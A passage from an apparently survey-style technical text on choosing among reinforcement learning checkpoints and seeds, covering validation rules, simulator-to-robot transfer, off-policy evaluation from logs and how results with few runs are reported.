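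Most of the runs reached a best score between −2.25 and −2.30, but one never got above −2.51. If the other nine were spread evenly over that range, discarding the poor run would reduce the standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.02. Di Natale and colleagues kept that run and reported the median over the ten seeds to limit its influence. The median describes a typical run well, but someone who trains only once might get a poor one.

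The score of −2.51 came from that run's best checkpoint, so choosing another checkpoint couldn't have fixed it, but choosing another run would have. In several other runs, performance dropped sharply for a few rounds of training and then recovered. The choice of checkpoint mattered in those runs because training could have ended during a slump.

### Three rules for choosing a checkpoint

The largest study of checkpoint selection in this area is by Echevarrieta and colleagues. They compared three rules that popular software libraries apply, often without the user noticing:

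- *Last policy:* keep whatever policy the run ends with.
- *Best by training data:* keep the policy with the highest average return over the most recent training episodes, in this case 50.
- *Best by validation:* interrupt training at intervals, run the current policy for a few separate episodes, in this case five, and keep the policy with the highest average.

Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven simulated tasks, with 30 seeds per task. Two of the tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs, use a simple two-dimensional simulator. The other five use MuJoCo and involve robots that swim, hop, walk or run. The researchers estimated the true performance of every policy produced during training by running it from 500 starting states. They used the same 500 states for all policies on a task, and these were different from the states used for validation.

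*Degradation* measures how far the current policy has fallen below the best one so far:

δ = (f_best − f_now) / (f_best − min(f_now, f_mean))

Here f is true performance and f_mean is its average over all policies the run has produced so far. Degradation is 0 if the current policy is the best yet and 1 if its performance equals the average. For example, if the best policy so far scores 900, the average is 500 and the current policy scores 700, degradation is 0.5.

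*Selection accuracy* measures how much of the run's range the chosen policy recovers:

α = (f_chosen − f_worst) / (f_best − f_worst)

If the worst policy has a value of 100, the best 900 and the chosen one 820, the accuracy is 0.9. Because validation takes time that the agent could have spent learning, f_best for the validation rule includes any better policy that the run would have reached in that time.

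The program tested the current policy whenever doing so would not push total validation time above about 20% of learning time, rather than at fixed intervals. It tested almost every policy on the two simple tasks, and tested less often and less regularly on the others. Poor policies often took less time to test because their episodes ended early, for example when a walking robot fell over.

Echevarrieta and colleagues applied each rule at every point in training and compared the true performance of the chosen policies. The table shows how often one rule beat another, excluding ties. Low degradation means below 0.25, and high means 0.75 or more. The convergence phase is the last part of training, when performance has levelled off.

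| Comparison | Phase | Low degradation | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last policy | All | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | All | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training data beats last policy | All | 44% | 61% | 80% |
| Validation beats last policy | Convergence | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | Convergence | 86% | 88% | 91% |

The training-data rule did worse than validation even though it averaged ten times as many episodes. Those episodes included exploratory actions and started from different states for different policies. Many also came from earlier versions of the policy, so a sudden drop in performance showed up late or not at all. On some tasks, averaging over more training episodes made the estimates worse.

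Five validation episodes were enough to put the checkpoints roughly in the right order. The rank correlation with the order from 500 episodes was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task, where 1 means that the two orders are identical. But these figures cover whole runs, from the untrained policy to the final one, and it is easy to tell an untrained policy from a good one. The correlation is probably much lower among the best few checkpoints.

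### How much the win rates prove

The 100% figure is unsurprising, because degradation is high only when the last policy is far below the best one, and almost any other sensible choice would then beat it. The results at low degradation are more informative, because the last policy is then close to the best and validation could easily do harm by picking a checkpoint that was just lucky. Validation lost about a third of those comparisons, or a fifth in the convergence phase. Users can't tell which row or column applies to them, because calculating degradation requires the true performance of every policy.

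A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the win. Median degradation was only 0.02 on the lander task, and the highest median was 0.44, on the two-legged MuJoCo walker. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided training into three phases, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. The last policy had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in 20 of them. The exception was the early phase on a four-legged robot, when users would rarely stop training. The policy chosen by validation reached 0.75 in all 21.

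This threshold is lenient, though. If a run's worst policy is worth 0 and its best 900, a policy worth 675 has an accuracy of 0.75, and many users would care about the missing 225 points. A median can also hide occasional collapses, which are the main reason to validate. The last-policy rule may therefore be less safe in an individual run than it looks from the medians.

Echevarrieta and colleagues chose the number of validation episodes and the 20% budget by trying 24 combinations on the same tasks. This favours validation, but probably only slightly, because they tuned the training-data rule the same way and the best settings for individual tasks were hardly better than the common ones. Five episodes was the smallest number they tried, and 20% was the largest budget. With a fixed budget, more episodes per test means fewer tests, so a good checkpoint can go untested. One or two episodes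 per test might have worked even better.

The main study tests choosing only among policies from the same run, which is its most important limitation for someone with several training runs. Accuracy compares the chosen policy with the best and worst from that run, so even a run that never learned the task can have an accuracy of 1. A high accuracy is evidence that the user will get the best policy in the run, but that policy may be useless.

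In an appendix, Echevarrieta and colleagues report a preliminary experiment on choosing across runs, in which they applied successive halving to the 30 runs on each task to decide which to keep training. At each stage, they used one of the three rules to choose a policy to represent each run. They then compared the policy that looked best overall with the one that was actually best. With validation on the 20% budget, accuracy stayed high on all seven tasks. With the other two rules, the median fell below 0.75 on the two-legged MuJoCo walker. Validation at one library's default intervals was also less accurate on two tasks, at close to 0.75.

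This is encouraging, but each task had only one pool of runs, and that pool had 30 runs, far more than most users train. The experiment doesn't measure how often a user with three or five runs would end up with a bad policy, or how much the chosen policies would differ if many users repeated the procedure.

### Choosing a controller on a physical machine

In a simulator, validation adds some computing time. Lange and colleagues used a physical cart-pole, where running one evaluation episode after every training episode doubled the time on the machine. They trained five controllers for 500 episodes each. Each evaluation lasted 400 steps, or 20 seconds, without exploratory actions. They scored each policy by its average cost per step, with lower scores being better.

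All five runs learned to swing up the pole and balance it at a similar pace. The lowest-cost checkpoints appeared after 74 to 108 training episodes. In their evaluation episodes, they took 59 to 72 steps to get the pole upright for good, then kept it an average of 1.3 to 1.7 degrees from vertical. Each was the best of hundreds of checkpoints evaluated on one episode each, so some probably ranked first by luck.

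The test also favoured early checkpoints. Each evaluation began after the program had finished updating the network, with the cart and pole wherever the previous training episode had left them. The updates took longer as data accumulated, so the pole had more time to slow down. Early in training, it was often still swinging when the evaluation began, which made the swing-up easier, but by about episode 200 it had practically stopped. Average costs rose slightly between episodes 120 and 200 in all five runs, which Lange and colleagues attribute to the harder starts.

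They therefore shortlisted five checkpoints from one run, based on cost, how soon the pole stayed up and how steadily the policy then balanced it. They tested each in five more trials of up to four minutes, starting from various positions with the pole nearly at rest. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five trials.

| Checkpoint (training episodes) | Steps until the pole stays up | Average deviation from vertical |
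|---|---|---|
| 74 | 75.6 ± 11.3 | 1.68° ± 0.07° |
| 105 | 844.8 ± 1,446.2 | 1.48° ± 0.05° |
| 134 | 71.4 ± 10.3 | 1.24° ± 0.06° |
| 160 | 91.0 ± 27.2 | 1.23° ± 0.05° |
| 206 | 77.8 ± 22.3 | 1.27° ± 0.10° |

Checkpoint 74 ranked first in the single-episode comparison, with a swing-up of 59 steps. In the longer trials it took about 76 steps, partly because of the winner's curse and partly because the starts were harder. Lange and colleagues chose checkpoint 134 instead.

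The strongest evidence for this choice is that the two checkpoints differ in steadiness by 0.44 degrees, more than ten times the standard error. Their swing-up times differ by only 4 steps, with a standard error of about 7, so either could be faster. Checkpoint 74 won originally because the swing-up accounts for most of the cost in a 20-second episode, so its less steady balancing had little effect on the total. Checkpoints 134, 160 and 206 are equally steady, and five trials are too few to tell which of them swings the pole up most reliably.

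Checkpoint 105 is more worrying. It looked fine in its original evaluation, but in several of the longer trials it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. A 20-second episode can easily miss this fault. A policy that drops the pole at random, once every two minutes on average, has an 85% chance of lasting 20 seconds without a drop but only a 14% chance of lasting four minutes. For a controller that has to run indefinitely, the length of the validation episodes matters as well as their number.

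The shortlist made the longer trials practical. Five trials of four minutes take 20 minutes per policy, so testing five policies took at most 100 minutes. Testing all of the first 200 checkpoints would have taken up to 67 hours. If none of the shortlisted checkpoints had been good, however, the longer trials could only have shown that, and someone would have had to go back to the other checkpoints.

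Training episodes could not replace separate evaluation, because stable and unstable policies looked alike in the training data. Even late in training, the program replaced about one action in 20 with a random one, which regularly made good policies drop the pole. Lange and colleagues consider it reasonable to shortlist policies by their performance in training on systems where exploration does less damage.

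#### The decline late in training

After about 200 episodes, the policies got worse in all five runs. Most policies from episodes 100 to 200 balanced the pole throughout their evaluation, but most later ones regularly let it lean too far, dropped it or strayed from the middle of the track. More data didn't help, at least up to episode 500. Lange and colleagues compare the decline to overfitting but don't settle on a cause.

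Keeping the last policy after the full 500 episodes would probably have given a poor controller in any of the five runs. Going back to earlier checkpoints solved this problem. Comparing only the final policies wouldn't have solved it, because all the runs had declined in much the same way.

Some of the worst evaluation scores after episode 200 were misleading. In most of these evaluations, the cart had started very close to the end of the track. When Lange and colleagues retested the same policies from random positions, the policies performed about as well as neighbouring ones. A rule that discards a policy after one terrible episode would have wrongly discarded them.

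Training a new policy for the same number of episodes as the best checkpoint does not reliably reproduce its performance. Lange and colleagues repeated the learning process on the same recorded data, adding one episode at a time, but started from different initial weights. After 134 episodes, the number behind the best checkpoint, the new policy needed 104 steps on average to get the pole upright for good, compared with 71 for the original. The new run's policy from one episode earlier needed only 72.

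#### A run with no good checkpoint

The five runs were similar partly because the cost fell gradually as the pole got closer to upright, which guided them towards the goal. In another experiment, Lange and colleagues trained five controllers with a cost that fell only when the pole was already near the top and the cart near the middle of the track. Four runs first found the low costs after roughly 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes. The fifth did not find them in 300 episodes and learned nothing useful.

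None of that run's checkpoints succeeded, but a single evaluation episode would have been enough to show that any of the other runs was better. The four successful runs also differed more than before. Their best checkpoints kept the pole within 1.2 to 3.3 degrees of vertical on average, so comparing them could also have led to a better choice of policy.

Adding one recorded episode of a successful swing-up to the initial data largely removed the delay. Two runs trained this way both succeeded, with their best checkpoints after 72 and 107 episodes. This is weak evidence that the failures are gone, because even if one run in five fails, two runs will both succeed 64% of the time. But recording one demonstration takes much less machine time than another training run, so it would be reasonable to try that before training more seeds.

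### A guarantee that requires exact measurement

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, give a theoretical argument for training several policies and selecting one. Their system controls the cooling of a data centre. It keeps a collection of policies from different algorithms, settings and seeds, all trained in a detailed simulation of the building. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in a fixed environment, and Π is the collection, then

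max over Π of J ≥ J(π) for every π in Π

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the selected policy will perform at least as well as any other in the collection. This is true by definition if the selected policy has the highest J, but finding that policy requires measuring J exactly. That is possible when every episode of a policy has the same return. When returns are noisy, the user selects the policy with the highest measured average, which may not have the highest J.

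A weaker guarantee survives. Suppose that every measured average, written Ĵ, is within ε of the true value. Let c be the chosen policy and b the truly best one. Then

J(c) ≥ Ĵ(c) − ε ≥ Ĵ(b) − ε ≥ J(b) − 2ε

The middle step holds because c had the highest measured average. So if all measurements are accurate to within 50 points, the chosen policy is at most 100 points worse than the best. If the measurements are pure noise, selection is no better than picking a policy at random and can pick the worst.

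Adding candidates makes the condition harder to satisfy, because each new one is another chance of a large measurement error. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a user has K policies trained on recorded data and a limited budget of further interaction for improving and comparing them. It measures success by *regret*, the gap between the best policy the user could have obtained and the one selected. Regret tends to grow with K, but the best available policy also improves as the pool grows, so the user can end up with a better policy even when regret is larger.

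Recorded data can make the comparison more accurate without many new episodes. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) proposes estimating each policy's performance from existing logs, then running a limited number of real episodes with the most promising policies. The real episodes are still necessary because the logs give poor estimates for policies that behave very differently from the controller that produced the data.

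Zhang and colleagues also suggest combining policies by voting or averaging instead of selecting one. The inequality doesn't cover this, because the combination is a new policy outside the collection. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both may be safe, but a policy that averages their steering drives straight into the obstacle.

### When every candidate has the same problem

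Selection can find a good policy only if training has produced one, which depends partly on the algorithm. Méndez and Thraves (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, used five algorithms to train agents that decide on each lap of a simulated race whether to stop for new tyres, and which type to fit. In races without competitors or chance events, all the algorithms except TRPO came close to the best possible strategy.

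In races with a full field of competitors and chance events, only PPO and a variant of it beat a conventional optimization method both in full simulations and in replays of 2024 races. PPO finished an average of 0.33 positions ahead of that method in the simulated races and 0.49 ahead in the replays, across eight circuits. A user who had trained only TRPO agents would probably have gained more by trying PPO than by training more seeds.

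A simple calculation shows why more seeds stop helping. Suppose that with probability q, something is wrong with the set-up itself and every run fails. Otherwise, each run fails independently with probability p. The probability that all n runs fail is then

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

With q = 10% and p = 30%, this is 37% for one run, 12.4% for three and 10.0% for ten. The first few runs remove most of the risk from unlucky seeds, but no number of runs can bring the total below 10%.

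Comparing candidates only with one another can hide this problem, since one of them always comes first. The remedy is to include a controller from outside the training process. In the flow-control experiment, the highest PPO score at any checkpoint was 3.11%, while a control law in the same paper scored 3.83%. The difference was not statistically significant with only three PPO seeds, but a user would at least want to test the law before installing the winning policy. Di Natale and colleagues had a stronger comparison, because they could calculate the best possible control of the room with perfect knowledge of the weather. Their agents used about as much energy as this ideal and had a little over 20% more discomfort, so better selection could have improved the results only a little.

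Good policies can also share a weakness. The room-temperature agents learned from noisy thermometer readings, and they generally heated or cooled slightly more than necessary to stay safely within the comfort limits. Choosing the best of ten such agents doesn't remove this tendency, and the user may not notice it if the validation episodes don't trigger it. Some of the peg-insertion policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) worked in simulation by dropping and re-grasping the peg, a trick prone to failure on a real robot.

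On the cart-pole, the later policies seemed less reliable when they started near the ends of the track. The cost function had steered the agents towards the middle early in training, so they had little practice elsewhere. For an application that has to start from the ends, Lange and colleagues recommend changing the cost function or starting training episodes there.

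## Validating when deployment conditions differ

Choosing a policy by validation improves deployment results only if policies that do better in validation also tend to do better in deployment. This is not guaranteed when validation takes place in a simulator and deployment on a robot. For example, a simulator gives good scores to peg-insertion policies that drop and re-grasp the peg, and running more validation episodes in it does not change this.

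### Why more validation episodes may not help

Let c be the correlation, across candidates, between true performance in validation and true performance in deployment. As before, r is the correlation between a policy's measured average and its true performance in validation. The measured average then has a correlation of r × c with deployed performance. If everything follows bell curves, picking the highest of n scores gives an expected gain in deployment of

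gain = s_d × r × c × E_n

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the candidates' deployed performance. More validation episodes bring r closer to 1 but do not change c. The table continues the example of ten working policies, with s_b = 100 and s_w = 150 in validation and s_d = 100 in deployment.

| Correlation c | 1 episode per policy | 5 episodes | 20 episodes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
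| 1 | 85 | 128 | 146 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 64 | 73 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| −0.3 | −26 | −38 | −44 | −46 |

At c = 0.5, choosing a policy with unlimited simulator episodes gives a gain of 77 points. Choosing with one robot episode per policy would give a gain of 85 points if robot episodes are as noisy as simulator episodes. When c is negative, choosing by simulator results does harm, and running more simulator episodes increases the harm.

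Deployment can lower c when some policies lose much more performance than others. If every policy loses 200 points on the robot, c does not fall. The order stays the same and the user still picks the right policy, but its validation score is 200 points too high as an estimate of its performance on the robot, and the winner's curse adds to that error.

Discarding failed runs is therefore safer than ranking good ones. Suppose moving to the robot changes each policy's performance by a random amount with a standard deviation of 100. If the pool includes failed runs and true performance in the simulator has a standard deviation of 350, c is 0.96. If the user removes the failed runs and that standard deviation drops to 50, c falls to 0.45.

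### From a simulator to a three-fingered robot

*Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* is an early example from the team that won the first phase of a 2021 competition, in which a three-fingered robot had to carry a cube along a series of target positions. The team trained policies with three seeds in a simulator, then tested each on 15 trajectories in the simulator and 15 on each of three real robots. They also tuned each policy further in a simulator that varied friction, masses and cube size between episodes, and repeated the tests. Scores are based on the cube's total distance from its target, so scores closer to zero are better.

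| Seed | Simulator | Real robots | Simulator, after tuning | Real robots, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5,447 | −11,129 | −5,825 | −8,922 |
| 123 | −6,376 | −9,417 | −6,253 | −7,030 |
| 200 | −7,277 | −15,045 | −6,147 | −8,535 |

Before tuning, seed 0 did best in the simulator but clearly worse than seed 123 on the real robots. Both gaps are too large to be episode noise. Based on the individual scores, the simulator gap is about six times its standard error, and the robot gap is more than three times. The researchers conclude that seed 0 had overfitted to the simulator. On the real robots, the cube seemed to slip from the fingers more easily, and policies sometimes got stuck pressing it against the wall.

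Choosing the policy by simulator score would still have avoided the worst one. Seed 0 scored slightly better on the robots than the three-seed average of −11,864, so this choice would have achieved some but not most of the possible gain.

After tuning, the order on the robots is the exact reverse of the order in the simulator. This is only weak evidence against the simulator, because its scores are now too close to distinguish the policies. They span 428 points, and the difference between the top and bottom seeds has a standard error of about 300. Three seeds are also too few to estimate c, since two unrelated rankings of three policies disagree about the best one two times in three.

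Tuning helped more than perfect selection could have. It raised the average on the robots to −8,162, while the best untuned policy scored −9,417.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked 30 seeds per method by simulated reward and ran the median one, rather than the best, on a real robot arm. This is a fair way to show what a method typically produces, but a user who wants the best controller would lose any gain from picking the top policy in simulation. Because only one policy per method ran on the robot, the comparison also can't show how differently the other 29 would have performed there.

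#### Simulators that rank policies correctly

*DREAM* (2026) compared success rates on a robot with those in a simulated copy of its workspace. It tested three kinds of policy, all trained on human demonstrations, on two tasks. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulator ranked no pair of policies in the wrong order. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in every case except one policy on one task, where the two matched. A simulator can therefore rank policies correctly even when it underestimates their success rates.

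Unrelated rankings of three policies would have a 1 in 36 chance of matching on both tasks, so the result is probably not luck. But the three policies had different architectures and very different success rates. Ranking ten seeds of one architecture is a harder test because the differences between them are much smaller.

A user can also combine many simulated trials with a few real ones, using the real trials to estimate the simulator's error and correct the simulated average. The benefit depends on the correlation h between the results of real and simulated trials that start from the same position. With unlimited simulated trials and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimate is 1 − h² times what the real trials alone would give. At h = 0.9, this is equivalent to running about five times as many real trials, but at h = 0.3 it reduces the variance by only 9%.

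*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes two ways to raise this correlation. The researchers used the same random seed for each real trial and its simulated counterpart. They also ran each simulated trial from 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real position and averaged the results, so that the simulated result depends less on the exact position.

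### Testing candidates under action noise

Another approach is to make the validation test harder in a way that resembles deployment. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* trained several seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions in the simulator, and chose the policy with the highest success rate under noise. The aim was to avoid policies that drop and re-grasp the peg, which requires precise timing and a gripper that behaves exactly as expected.

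The idea is plausible, since noise should hurt a policy that depends on exact movements more than one with a margin for error. But the published evidence is limited. The researchers report that success under noise "correlates well with real-world performance", but don't give the correlation, the number of seeds or the results for the rejected policies.

The chosen policy relied on exact object positions, which the simulator provides, so it did not control the real robot directly either. Instead, the researchers used it to generate 80,000 simulated episodes and trained a second policy to imitate it from camera images. The second policy inserted the peg in 35 of 41 real attempts, screwed in a table leg in 31 of 55 and assembled a drawer in 8 of 52. The drawer had been its best task in the simulator, with a success rate of 84%. The real attempts allowed repeated tries until a person had to intervene,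 so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but the noise test clearly didn't ensure transfer on every task.

Trying the method takes little more computing time than ordinary validation. The noise should resemble the errors expected on the robot, because too much noise could favour slow or overly cautious policies.

### A stated rule instead of hand-picking

Once training has levelled off, a run contains many checkpoints with similar rewards. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, point out that researchers usually choose among them by trying promising ones on the robot until one works well. They propose ranking policies by a worst-case score instead.

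Let q(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s in the simulator, and R(s) the reward there. On the robot, the shares will be different. Khor and Weng look for the alternative shares w(s) that give the lowest average reward while staying close to q:

minimize Σ w(s) R(s), subject to Σ w(s) = 1, w(s) ≥ 0 and Σ w(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

The number k limits how far the shares can move. The last condition also keeps the KL divergence between w and q at or below k, and it makes the problem easy for standard software to solve.

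For small k, there is a simple formula for the answer. Write w(s) = q(s)(1 + u(s)). Because the shares still add up to 1, u averages to zero under q, and the last condition limits its variance to k. The change in average reward is the covariance of u and R, which can't be lower than −√k times the standard deviation of R. The worst-case score is therefore

average reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward

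This has the same form as the LCB score of Flageat and colleagues, but uses the variation in reward between states instead of between episodes.

Khor and Weng also present a theorem that the worst-case score ranks policies at least as reliably as the plain average, for any k and however inaccurate the simulator is. This can't be true in general. Suppose policy A has an average reward of 0.80 per step with a standard deviation of 0.30, and policy B has 0.76 with 0.05. At k = 0.25, their worst-case scores are 0.65 and 0.735. If the simulator is exact, A is better on the robot and the plain average ranks it first, but the worst-case score ranks B first. The proof assumes that shifting weight towards low rewards always reduces the variance. But if a policy earns 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, shifting weight until the states where it earns 1 carry only 70% of the total raises the variance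 from 0.09 to 0.21.

The rule could still work well in practice, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. Khor and Weng trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, using two seeds. They selected 13 checkpoints and had the real robot step in place with each. Training reward had a negative rank correlation with real performance, and scores from a second simulator had a correlation under 0.25. The worst-case score had a correlation of 0.55 at the best value of k. Two unrelated rankings of 13 policies would have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in twenty, and trying several values of k makes such a chance result more likely.

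They also ran five checkpoints over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The plain simulator average put all five in the correct order on a reward that combined upright posture, steadiness and moderate joint movement. On a reward that measured only how upright and steady the torso was, its rank correlation was −0.3, and using the worst-case score instead raised the correlation to as much as 0.9. How well a simulator ranks policies can therefore depend on the performance measure, though with five policies a correlation of −0.3 can easily occur by chance.

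Khor and Weng leave open how to set k. If a user has to compare several values by using results from the robot, this brings back some of the trial and error. A user with one robot and several similar projects might reasonably choose k on one project and reuse it for the next.

### When recorded data replace robot trials

Ranking policies by a number calculated from recordings would save the time a person spends on robot trials. Cowling (2026) tested this approach in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, with 82 trained policies and 930 trials on a low-cost arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball lying among red ones and drop it in a basket. The policies learned by imitation, copying recorded human demonstrations without receiving a reward. The size of the differences between them is therefore no guide to reinforcement learning, but the problem of measuring those differences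 is similar.

Cowling kept 25 demonstrations out of training and calculated each policy's *hold-out error*, the average difference between its actions and the person's in those demonstrations. Four seeds of SmolVLA, a pretrained model that takes images and a written instruction, were trained on the same 200 demonstrations. Their hold-out errors were within about 1% of each other, but in ten robot trials each, they moved the arm from its resting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 trials, and succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7.

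Hold-out error did not detectably predict success among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations. When policies of the same type were trained on different numbers of demonstrations, lower error went with more success, with rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. But more demonstrations both lower error and raise success, and Cowling found that the number of demonstrations alone would produce correlations about as strong. Across types, ranking by hold-out error nearly reversed the ranking by success, and the type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. Part of this reversal arises because Cowling scored some types over longer stretches of predicted actions, which raises their error.

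The main cause was that many policies never moved the arm. In the demonstrations, the person always moves eventually, so a hold-out set made of demonstrations can't contain this failure. The recordings also began with a median of 2.8 idle seconds, during which a policy that stays still is correct. When Cowling removed the idle seconds from the training data of one type of policy, successes in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, but the hold-out error, calculated on similarly trimmed recordings, got slightly worse.

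Among the trials in which SmolVLA did start, hold-out error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. This correlation again covers policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data may explain much of it.

Validation can only detect failures that can occur during the test. If every validation episode starts with the pole already swinging, or the robot's hand already near the object, it could miss a reinforcement learning policy that stays still at the start of deployment. For the arm, Cowling suggests showing each policy the opening camera frames and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has tested whether this predicts how often the real arm starts moving. A few real trials would also work, since a policy that starts moving in only 20% of trials has a 96% chance of staying still in at least one of two.

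### The same policy on different days

Deployment conditions can change even if the robot and the task stay the same. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports the robot trials behind these comparisons, in which Cowling tested some policies more than once with the balls in the same ten positions. Across twelve pairs of tests, the number of successes out of ten differed by an average of 2. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 paired trials, close to the 44 expected if every trial were an independent draw, so most of the variation was ordinary noise between episodes.

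One policy succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and then, six days later, in 2 of 10. Two tests of an unchanged policy would differ this much about 7% of the time, so one such difference among twelve pairs of tests is not strong evidence that anything had changed. But the only other seed trained on the same data succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, so the second test would have changed which of the two policies a user picked.

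Success rates may also really differ between days. The room's brightness varied between tests, and in a separate experiment, brighter light made one type of policy start in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. If one day's conditions shift a policy's success rate, running more trials that day can't average out the shift. Testing policy A on Monday and policy B on Thursday mixes differences between the policies with differences between the days. It is better to alternate between the candidates and, if the controller will run for months, to spread the trials over several days.

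### Estimating performance from logs

Sometimes a user can't run any test episodes, for example when the policy would choose treatments for patients. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of what another controller did to estimate how well a new policy would do. There are two common methods.

*Importance sampling* reweights the logged episodes. If the old controller b chose action a in state s with probability b(a | s), and the candidate π would choose it with probability π(a | s), each episode gets the weight

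wᵢ = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

and the estimate is Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Gᵢ is the episode's return. Episodes that the candidate would probably have produced count for more. Suppose the old controller chose left or right with equal probability, and the candidate goes left 90% of the time. An episode with three moves to the left gets a weight of 5.8, and one with three to the right 0.008. After 20 moves to the left, the weight is about 127,000, so in long episodes a few lucky matches can determine the whole estimate. If the old controller always made the same choice in each state, the logs contain nothing about a candidate that would choose differently.

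*Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a network to predict the candidate's future reward. For every logged step from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, it repeatedly moves the prediction Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the candidate would take next. The average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states is the estimate. This suits an algorithm like the one on Lange and colleagues' cart-pole, which already learns from stored steps in a similar way. The weakness is that Q has to guess the value of actions that the logs rarely or never contain. If the user trains and evaluates the policies on the same logs, both networks may overrate the same untried action.

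When choosing between policies, ranking them correctly matters more than estimating each one's value accurately. But *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that most research had focused on estimating the value of a single policy. It proposes calculating a probability distribution for each policy's value and using these distributions to choose.

#### Why one split of the data can mislead

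A user can keep training and evaluation separate by splitting the logs into a training set and a validation set. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) show that with little data, the result can depend heavily on the split. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 1,000 patients, the same algorithm and settings produced policies of very different quality from different splits, and the estimated scores also varied widely.

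Good outcomes can be rare in the logs. Suppose only 3 of 200 logged episodes earned a high reward. If the user randomly splits the episodes in half for training and validation, all three land in the same set about 25% of the time. Then either the training set has no successes to learn from, or the validation set has none that could reveal a good policy. If 80% of the episodes go to training, that chance rises to 52%.

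Nie and colleagues prove that for some tasks and datasets, a single split has a substantial probability of picking the wrong candidate, with a large loss of performance, while averaging over enough splits makes the right choice almost certain. The proof is by example, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for every dataset. Splitting the same 200 episodes repeatedly also doesn't add any new successes to the data.

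One procedure randomly splits the data into two halves, and repeats this K times. For each split, it trains every combination of algorithm and settings on one half and estimates the resulting policy's performance using the other. It then picks the combination with the highest average estimate and retrains it on all the data. In simulated healthcare, education and robot tasks, this generally produced better policies than choosing with a single split.

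Validating on one episode at a time would not work with importance sampling. With a single episode, the estimate is wG/w = G, so every candidate gets the same score.

The procedure selects an algorithm and its settings, not a trained policy. The deployed policy comes from a new training run, which may turn out badly if identically configured runs vary a lot. A user could train the winning combination with several seeds, but would need another way to choose among the resulting policies, since no data remain for validation.

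### Adding a few live episodes

The method in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, which combines logged estimates with a small number of live episodes, has four steps:

1. Estimate every candidate's performance from the logs.
2. Compare the actions that the candidates would take in the same states, and treat policies with similar actions as likely to perform similarly.
3. Run the candidate that looks most worth testing, based on its estimated performance and how uncertain the estimate is.
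4. Update the estimates for all candidates and repeat until the budget runs out.

The method uses a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown performances as jointly bell-shaped. Let K(i, j) be the covariance between the performances of policies i and j, and v the variance of a single episode's return. After one episode with policy i, the estimate for policy j changes by

K(i, j) / (K(i, i) + v) × (return of i − previous estimate for i)

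For example, suppose policies A, B and C all have estimates of 600 points, each with a standard deviation of 100, and v is 22,500. A and B act similarly, so their correlation is 0.8, while C is uncorrelated with both. If A then scores 900 in one episode, its estimate rises to 692. B's estimate rises to 674 although B wasn't tested, and C's stays at 600.

*Active Offline Policy Selection* reports that, in benchmarks with many candidate policies, combining logs with live episodes led to better choices than using either alone. A few live interactions were enough to improve on the choices made from logs alone. This matters most on robots, where testing each policy thoroughly can take thousands of interactions.

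The shared updates rely on the assumption that similar actions lead to similar returns. This assumption can fail for fragile policies like those Rahn and colleagues studied, where a single misstep can turn success into failure. Two such policies can choose similar actions in nearly every logged state and still differ greatly in performance, so a good score for one would wrongly raise the estimate for the other. The user should therefore run several episodes with the chosen policy itself before installing it.

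## Reporting several runs and a chosen policy

When a user reports on a policy they have chosen and tested, some readers will want to know how good that policy is, and others how good a policy they would get by training their own. Published results often show neither, because they average a few runs or describe only the best ones.

### Few runs, and sometimes only the best

Henderson and colleagues (2017) listed how many runs seven well-known papers used for their results. Five papers used between three and nine runs. The other two reported only their best runs, the top five in Mnih and colleagues (2016) and the top two or three in Wu and colleagues (2017).

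If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the algorithm's mean, and the best two about 1.27. A reader who doesn't know how many runs the researchers left out can't correct for this.

Reporting the highest return instead of the average can also reverse a comparison. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on a simulated one-legged robot with two public implementations. The second had a higher average return than the first (2,965 against 2,021), but the first had the higher maximum average return (3,229 against 3,034).

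Three to ten runs are typical, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). One reason for using so few is computing time. The paper reports that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

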